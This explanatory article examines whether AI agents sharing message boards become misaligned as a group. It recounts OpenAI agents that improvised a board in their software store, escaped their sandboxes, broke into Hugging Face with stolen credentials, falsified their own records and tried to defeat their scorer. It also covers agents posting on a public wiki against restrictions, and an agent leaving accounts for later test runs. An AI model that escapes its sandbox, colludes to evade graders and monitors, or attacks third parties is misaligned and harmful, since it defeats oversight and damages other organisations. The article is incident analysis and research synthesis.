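# Can AI agents that share a message board become misaligned as a group?

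## What is a shared message board for AI agents, and what counts as collective misalignment?

A shared message board for AI agents is any place where several agents can leave text that others read later, such as a forum, a folder, a wiki, a code repository or a software cache. Developers often provide one so that agents working in parallel can divide a job and share what they find. Agents have also improvised boards when their developers wanted to keep them apart. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents did this in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

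Collective misalignment is group behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended. The term exists because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Whether shared boards produce such failures is an empirical question, and it is confusing partly because researchers use "collective misalignment" to mean different things.

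### What an agent sees

Reid and colleagues broadly define an AI agent as any AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a goal. The agents that use message boards are a narrower class, consisting of language models that run in a loop with tools and work on an assigned task over many steps. At each step, the model receives text, writes some reasoning, and picks an action such as running a command or posting a message. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the model's next step.

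That stretch of text is the agent's context. Apart from what the model learned in training, it is the only information the agent has, and its length is limited. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents share a group chat and work eight hours a day. Each session opens with a prompt that covers who the agent is, its tools, its current goal, the recent chat and a memory file the agent wrote. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. It condenses the file when it gets too long, and the next session starts without anything the agent left out or cut.

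Context also accounts for much of the difference between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only two other sources, the scaffolding and the underlying model. When 30 agents with the same model started a game-programming project simultaneously, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. A message on a board may therefore reach many agents that tend to react similarly.

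A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run programs and edit files without reaching outside systems. Developers put agents in separate sandboxes partly for safety and partly so that test scores show what each agent can do without help. An unsanctioned message board weakens this separation by letting agents communicate between sandboxes.

A message board differs from a chat line because its text remains after a run ends, even though the agent loses its context and unfinished reasoning. An agent that starts days later can begin from its predecessor's conclusions. Agents in the AI Village deliberately leave handoff notes and lessons learned in Google and GitHub accounts for later versions of themselves. Mistakes can persist in the same way. Kozobarich found that an agent can drop the uncertainty from a guess when summarising it. The next reader may then take the guess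 as settled fact, and other agents may base decisions on it. But AI Village agents also write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and histories that no one reads, so the existence of a board is poor evidence that anything on it influenced other agents.

Much of the evidence about boards comes from tests in which an automatic scorer decides whether an agent has passed its task. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task-setter did not intend, and it is cheating when the agent knows the rule it breaks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, created a clear case using programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and only forbidden code could pass. Investigators can sometimes also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. This text is useful evidence,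 but Vaid warns that it can omit the real causes of behaviour, and so gives more weight to experiments that changed a single label on the board than to the reasons agents gave.

### From blackboards to forums

Shared message boards for programs are older than language models. In Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s, several specialist programs worked on the same utterance by reading and writing to a common store called the "blackboard". One program might post a guess at a word, another that handled phrases would strengthen or reject it, and a scheduler decided which program acted next. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from Hearsay-II through "tuple spaces", which are shared pools of data from which any program can pick up a record, and logs that programs can add to but not rewrite. The paper's own test system for language-model agents uses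 simple blackboards that agents can read and add to. The experimenter decides which agents share which board, partly because a single board for all agents would fill each agent's context with irrelevant messages.

In Hearsay-II, an older blackboard system, specialist programs exchanged entries of a prescribed kind, whereas agents today write free prose. A language model may take a sentence on the board as information, as an instruction, or as a sign of what the group permits, and the format doesn't determine which.

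Current boards vary a good deal. Anthropic gave its agents a forum and a code repository. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a team of programming agents worked through a ticketing system and a shared codebase. The board in Vaid's team experiments was only a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

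### Whose goal, and whose board

Two questions sort the cases: whether the agents have a common goal, and whether the developers provided the board.

Agents that use a sanctioned board may share a goal. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents on a sanctioned board can also have separate goals, as in the AI Village during the weeks when each agent picks its own. Agents' goals may also be incompatible. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. They had no forum, but in some runs they left apologies and arranged a truce in files and in the notes attached to their code changes.

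The agents on the unsanctioned board of July 2026 had many separate tasks. Agents also took over a public wiki, where collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on web-lookup tasks. Agents with separate tasks can still share an interest if the same kind of scorer grades them all, because a trick that fools it helps every agent.

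Agents could share a goal but communicate through an unsanctioned board. For example, an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it might find a way to confer before the review. The review would then be worth very little, even though both would be trying to produce a working product.

### Three meanings of one phrase

In its simplest sense, "collective misalignment" means that a group of agents acts against its developers' intent. For example, agents told to work alone might pool their notes and use them to pass tests they have not really solved. The standard is what someone outside the group wanted, so a claim of misalignment has to specify whose intent it refers to. Shen and colleagues used the rules that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Their teams of agents served the client's business goals better than a single agent did, but followed those rules less closely. A client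 who cared only about profit might not have considered the teams misaligned.

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt a position because other agents hold it. Researchers who study it usually use "collective misalignment" differently, to mean that a group settles on an option its members do not favour individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of agents choosing between two words and earning points if they matched. In one case, single agents leaned towards the first word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second.

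Flint and colleagues say that their notion does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. They also count cases in which a group only exaggerates a preference its members already had. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) use a different measure in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They treat the opinion a group reaches from an even split as its natural one, and call the group misaligned when an initial majority leads it to the opposite opinion. This measure compares one group outcome with another, so it does not show what an agent would have said alone.

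Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, applies the term "collective misalignment" to permissible messages that together support a forbidden act. Suppose one agent posts that the backup job is slowing down a release, and another posts that yesterday's copy is intact. Both reports are true and within the rules, but an agent that reads them together may switch off the backups, which a standing rule forbids. Chidichimo tested decisions like this about backups and audit logging, which records who did what on a system. A monitor (a person, program or separate model that reads agents' messages or actions to detect unwanted behaviour) could miss the violation if it judges one message at a time, because it could approve every one of them.

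A group can be misaligned in one of these senses but not in another. Its members can settle on a word they disfavour without any developer minding, and agents can cheat together while each does what it would have favoured alone. A result about one sense is not evidence about another without further argument. If a study does not define collective misalignment, it is safest to assume the broad sense, which is departure from what developers or users intended.

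### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures more systematically, by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In a demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

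Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though cooperation could have left some better off and nobody worse off. A small example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

Unsanctioned boards are most naturally classed as collusion, and Anderson classes the July 2026 incident that way in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. This requires a fairly loose definition, because collusion ordinarily means cooperating in secret at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to undesirable cooperation between agents with complementary interests, and the definition on collusion.wiki requires only that agents cooperate for an advantage on their task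 in a way their developers did not intend. The broader meaning matters for safety because many schemes for controlling AI systems, such as having one model check another, work only if the systems do not cooperate.

Some of what is called collective misalignment does not fit this scheme. The agents in the word game share an incentive to match, and they do match, so they have coordinated well by Hammond and colleagues' standard. The backup example is collusion only if the agents were working together towards the forbidden act. If they weren't, it is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, in which innocuous parts combine into something with new goals or abilities. They list emergent agency as a risk factor, which makes failures more likely, rather than as a type of failure.

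### The isolation baseline

Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. We can apply the same principle to message boards by testing whether agents behave worse as a group than they do in isolation. The baseline is the same agents doing the same tasks with no way to communicate. If they cheat just as often in isolation, the board did not cause the cheating, however alarming its messages may look.

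Comparing agents in teams with agents working alone can mislead if their instructions differ. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and no agent had read anything from another. Vaid traced the difference to one extra sentence that only the teams received, telling them that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

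Shen and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent of the same model doing the whole job. The lone agent refused more often, and refusing earned a perfect ethics score. For Claude Opus 4.1, leaving out the refusals reduced the lone agent's lead from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so most of the gap remained. But a team also splits the work into narrow pieces as well as communicating, and Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the splitting. Their result is therefore good evidence that an organisation of agents can behave worse than one agent, but weaker evidence about the effect of communication itself.

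Claims about what a group can achieve also need care. Anthropic's agents with a forum found 266 security flaws, while its independent agents found 21, but the forum agents used about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. In the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search, both sets of agents found about as many flaws for the same amount of text.

Anderson notes that even a clear difference from the baseline has two possible explanations. Contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or the group as a whole may be worse than its members even though none of them has changed. Outside the laboratory, there is seldom a baseline. Agents that find an unsanctioned board may well have already been looking for a way to cheat, so comparing them with agents that never found it may reveal little about the board's effect.

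## What happened when about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared board in July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended it to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that some of them had improvised, and about 700 went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

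Three organisations have published first-hand accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, together with a longer technical report. On the same day, METR published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It gives by far the fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another.

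### An earlier board

Before the July board, agents had already left each other messages in a shared software store, which OpenAI ran so that they could install packages without going online. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking others to upload it. OpenAI says in its technical report that other agents began finding such notes the next day, and agents kept adding requests of their own. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet partly by using what they had read in the notes.

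OpenAI's staff saw some of this. An internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down, and responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

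According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. If so, the responders' findings from 27 June never reached the leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a harsher account, in which the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Erasing the messages also didn't change the model that most of the July agents ran on, an internal research model that had been in training while the old board was up.

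### From a request for help to an attack

The restarted tests involved tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had one of these tasks. While looking for another way to the flag, it noticed that it could create folders in the software store and that other agents could read their names. Late on 8 July it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. It did not know that some agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier. Its board soon drew far more traffic than theirs.

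Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Agents that found the board were often thrilled, and one wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 seems to have believed that the others had all discovered messaging for themselves.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the flag. They assumed a model would read the record of their work and fail them. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", and agents warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

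So the group tried to beat a check that did not exist. Its largest projects aimed to make impossible tasks solvable, falsify the agents' own records, or tamper with the scoring. OpenAI says none of this work improved scores. METR is more cautious, because many agents stopped abruptly before they could submit anything and METR did not closely study what the others submitted.

Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues about the scorer there, such as records of earlier test runs. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c found some that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing.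 By about 16:00 UTC, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

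At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why. It suspects that an outside process ended them, because it saw no agent on the board discussing a time when many budgets would run out. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, and one of them posted that its credential no longer worked.

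### How the companies found out

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, partly with AI that sorts its security alerts. Commercial models refused to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. It concluded that an autonomous system had acted through a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

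The disclosure describes the intruder as a single "actor" with an agent framework, perhaps running a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. That was a reasonable reading of the logs, which recorded what the agents did to Hugging Face. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the company could see hundreds of agents with separate assignments exchanging messages inside another company's software store.

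OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and on 19 July an alert there led staff to begin shutting ExploitGym down. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from a talk OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it found out that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note in the store.

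On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control, according to OpenAI. METR also saw traces of a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July and picked up its customs, but those agents fell outside the dates METR had agreed to study.

### Handles, mailboxes and vetoes

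The agents mostly shared information and asked questions. METR classified about 37,000 messages from 7 to 13 July as sharing information or ideas and 19,000 as questions or requests. Fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait. Agents also sent more than 5,000 files, which they had to split into hundreds of thousands of pieces because of the small message size limit.

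Agents gave themselves handles, often taken from the name or number of their task. Those with the same task could then find each other, and some formed teams. METR at first doubted that each handle belonged to one agent, but found that it usually did after tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. Messages began with the same two letters so that they would appear at the top of the listing. Many ended with the heading under which the sender would look for a reply.

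Personal mailboxes show how a custom could catch on. An agent created and announced the first clear one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent, which apparently had not seen the first mailbox, had the same idea while struggling with the length of the main listing. It told others to leave replies in its mailbox, and an agent on the same task eventually did. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after the second. Within minutes, a different agent had inspected it, reasoned that a mailbox would be easier than searching the whole board, and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. This is the first case in which METR could show that an agent copied the idea rather than inventing it independently.

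The board also gained a manager, an agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on everything the group had learned and let it take over. The new agent decided that too much effort was being duplicated and began assigning work in hundreds of messages. It sent close to a fifth of all assignments on 9 July and about a twentieth by 11 July. METR estimates that it sent roughly a tenth over its active periods. Its influence was wider than that because agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

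Several other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into "lanes". The first coordinator gave out some assignments, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets, and seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection.

Agents also had rules for shared property. A file could have an owner, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

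The same rules sometimes had almost no effect. One agent proposed a riskier step and gave the other agents about 40 seconds to veto it, and none did. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that ignored requests to pause while its output blocked everyone else's queue.

Agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any handle. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. Each signing agent published a key under its handle, which others could use to check that later messages came from whoever had published the key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages had the same author,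 but not that the author was authorized to give orders. At least one agent followed a signed message without checking the signature.

The group solved problems unevenly. Sandboxes sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent memory but not its posts on the board, so one agent found messages it did not remember writing. Agents trying to predict these resets first blamed a shortage of computer memory, dropped that explanation when they found counterexamples, and eventually built an automatic system to time the resets. In the meantime, one agent made a confident forecast from almost no data, which others soon refuted. Another persuaded other agents to rush an experiment before a predicted wave of resets that never came.

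METR believes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a lot of time. It also concedes that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way past the scorer, which was their main aim.

### Volunteers

Agents that share a board can learn from an experiment even if the agent that ran it does not survive. Some experiments gave results only after the agent had submitted its work and shut down. Others were likely to wreck the agent's sandbox or its target program, after which the agent would almost certainly fail. METR found that progress on the large projects often depended on agents that were willing to take such risks.

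The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left. On 9 July one agent urged another to try something that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed and promised to report back, but it went silent, and its transcript ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes the other agents expressed growing worry, declared the loss permanent, and told everyone not to repeat the test.

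Some recruits were reluctant. One agent promised to take down its own target, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it did. In a separate case, agents persuaded another agent with a very large budget to end its run early for an experiment, but METR does not know the outcome of that case either.

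The agent that had first suggested one of these experiments was more careful with its own task. It prepared an ambitious version of the experiment, estimated the risk, and removed that version minutes before submitting.

METR describes the volunteers' reasoning as altruistic, and some of them did write that they would gain nothing. But several also thought that being poisoned left them with little to lose. They were wrong, because a poisoned agent already had the right flag and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it at any time. Those agents gave up a pass because of a belief about the scorer that they had picked up from a paper and from each other.

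METR found that agents mostly shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and it noticed none that only used the others' work without contributing. OpenAI, by contrast, describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help. Both kinds of behaviour occurred, but METR's scans suggest that explicit trades made up a very small part of the traffic.

### Who held back

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. METR describes one agent that saw the attack, called it malicious and decided to take no part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because that could cause harm, but kept using the stolen credentials.

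OpenAI writes that a number of agents "walked away", and quotes the reasoning of two. It adds that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the post it prints in support shows only an agent declining to take part. Neither account gives the number of refusals. The participation figures limit how many there could have been among the 533 agents already on the board, since fewer than one in ten of them stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

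In the clearest case of restraint, an agent that had found someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was concerned that this might count as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The first agent recorded the objector's handle as 38148C. Apart from the capital letter, this is the handle of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got private data out of the company's servers. They were probably the same agent, which would mean that it objected to deceiving a person while it was trying to break into the company.

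Posts on the board could also lead an agent to abandon its caution. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

None of the agents told a human. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that even considered doing so and found between three and six. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the matter on the board instead, including one that had found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment. As far as METR could tell, agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people and were far more concerned with automatic checks. The strongest examples METR found of deceiving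 people were malicious changes to Hugging Face's files that agents had given harmless descriptions.

### How good the evidence is

OpenAI set many of the terms of METR's investigation. The two agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the investigators saw because they had only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt.

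The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had earlier proposed both questions for this kind of investigation. The most serious objection to the terms is that they also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a board and let the work go on, and the public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI itself. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

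OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and withheld details of how it had trained the research model and how large the agents' budgets were. METR states that it noted in the text any other removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings, but the report's praise for OpenAI's openness deserves less weight than its counts.

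The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR tested the combined set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely author for nearly all the rest, so the set can be missing only a few participants.

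METR discovered only on its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. It would have missed this in the two-day visit that OpenAI originally planned. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false output. All of it came from small, obvious tests, but METR cannot exclude subtler cases that it missed. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received, or if OpenAI overlooked the cases that METR found.

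Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the humans did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change had been labeled harmless to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board. METR did not catch it lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

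The message counts are more reliable than some of the other numbers because they came from simple text searches. The figure of 700 attackers and the finding that a handful of agents thought of alerting humans depended on a model's judgement. Most of the anecdotes did too, and the investigators often could not check them against the full transcript.

The transcripts also come only from agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR had no matching set from agents that never found the board. It could not produce one by rerunning the research model without a board, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

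## Do agents start communicating on their own in other settings?

Agents outside the July incident have also set up boards that their developers had not planned. While agents were leaving notes in OpenAI's software store in May and June 2026, another group was writing to a public wiki in German. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught an agent running on an Anthropic model leaving messages for other agents. People found these cases through a security alert and by searching the web, so we can learn little from them about how often agents communicate when they can. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents running on 13 models a board that they could use or ignore.

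### The German wiki

In late May, agents began writing to DSEwiki, a 25-year-old programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Over six weeks they posted under about 3,700 names they chose themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

On collusion.wiki, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues work out the agents' task from what the agents posted. An agent usually had to answer five questions by looking things up on the web. In one example, the agent believed it had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, when it could search and experiment without knowing what would come next, followed by about 65 seconds for a follow-up question. If several agents got the same questions, the first to reach one could save the others a rushed search by posting the answer.

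OpenAI wanted these agents to read the web without writing to it, but the agents got around the restriction. Their earliest posts on DSEwiki, from 24 May, were lists of links that helped with the tasks. On 16 June traffic jumped, and agents began to address one another, ask for answers and pool results. One post reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third question. Agents also tried to predict their future questions, shared a way to bypass other network limits and impersonated the site's moderators.

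It is harder to say how much of this was cooperation. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page at around the same time came from two different agents. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names at random to estimate the count to expect if the timing of edits were unrelated to which agent made them. The first analysis seemed to show strong coordination, but only because the program had discarded every pair by a single agent before counting. After the correction, edits close together came from the same agent more often than expected by chance.

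Agents may still have been relying on each other, because an agent can read an answer and use it without editing the page. But the result means that a burst of edits on one page is poor evidence of a conversation. Murtuza also searched for words that agents used when passing things on, such as "relay" and "confirmed", and on that basis classed 4,320 revisions (31.6%) as messages between agents. In at least one case that Murtuza cites from the original investigation, an agent accepted worse performance to help another that had fallen behind, much as some volunteers did in July.

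A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, spent weeks deleting them by hand, and restored the vandalised front page at least nine times. On 19 June, an agent worked out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and made a backup that would last longer. Murtuza found 62 revisions in which agents recreated a deleted page, but activity on a page generally fell sharply after the moderator deleted it.

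### Whose agents they were, and who knew

Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Because anyone can choose any name on a wiki, Von Arx and colleagues had to infer where the agents came from, but OpenAI has since confirmed that they were its own. The task's purpose remains uncertain, because the investigators could not tell whether it was part of training or testing. They also had no access to the agents' chains of thought, which might have shown whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule.

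Von Arx and colleagues think that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. One reason is that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the July agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach it. But the two groups started at nearly the same time. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, a day before the first note appeared in OpenAI's software store. This could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have begun using a model that was more inclined to look for other agents, and we can't tell from the posts which explanation is right.

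The date OpenAI found out matters more. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the 30 days before 22 June, but that day they abruptly stopped, and they returned only on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited. Von Arx and colleagues infer that staff discovered the board and shut the agents down. The test might simply have ended on 22 June, but that would not explain the visits. If they are right, some people at OpenAI knew that agents were using a public wiki as a message board almost a week before others at the company let a run continue in which agents were using the software store the same way.

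OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. It acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, a day after the investigators and the news agency Reuters made it public. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to stay silent. According to Nolan, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that executives had.

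In its statement, OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that shows up in training, testing or use, and it promised to develop a framework. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but did not say when. The date matters because the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe ones.

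### Searching for more boards

Once the wiki data was public, volunteers searched for the same agents on other sites. They looked for text that also appeared on the wiki, similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators agreed the agents had used more than ten further sites. The non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim.

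The sites described in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer task. The article also describes agents that collected other people's access keys and used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI site.

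Most of the finds are much smaller. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes them as typically a handful of posts, often unconfirmed, and says volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI's statement mentions "several internet sites" without naming them. OpenAI later said a wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

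The searches are good evidence that the wiki agents tried many places, but weaker evidence that other groups of agents do the same. The searchers started from traces of this one group, so they could easily have missed a group with different tasks and naming habits.

### Messages for the next test run

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case involving a different developer. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most were part of one agent's long attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code.

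One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be independent, and a run that starts with another agent's accounts no longer measures what the model can do by itself.

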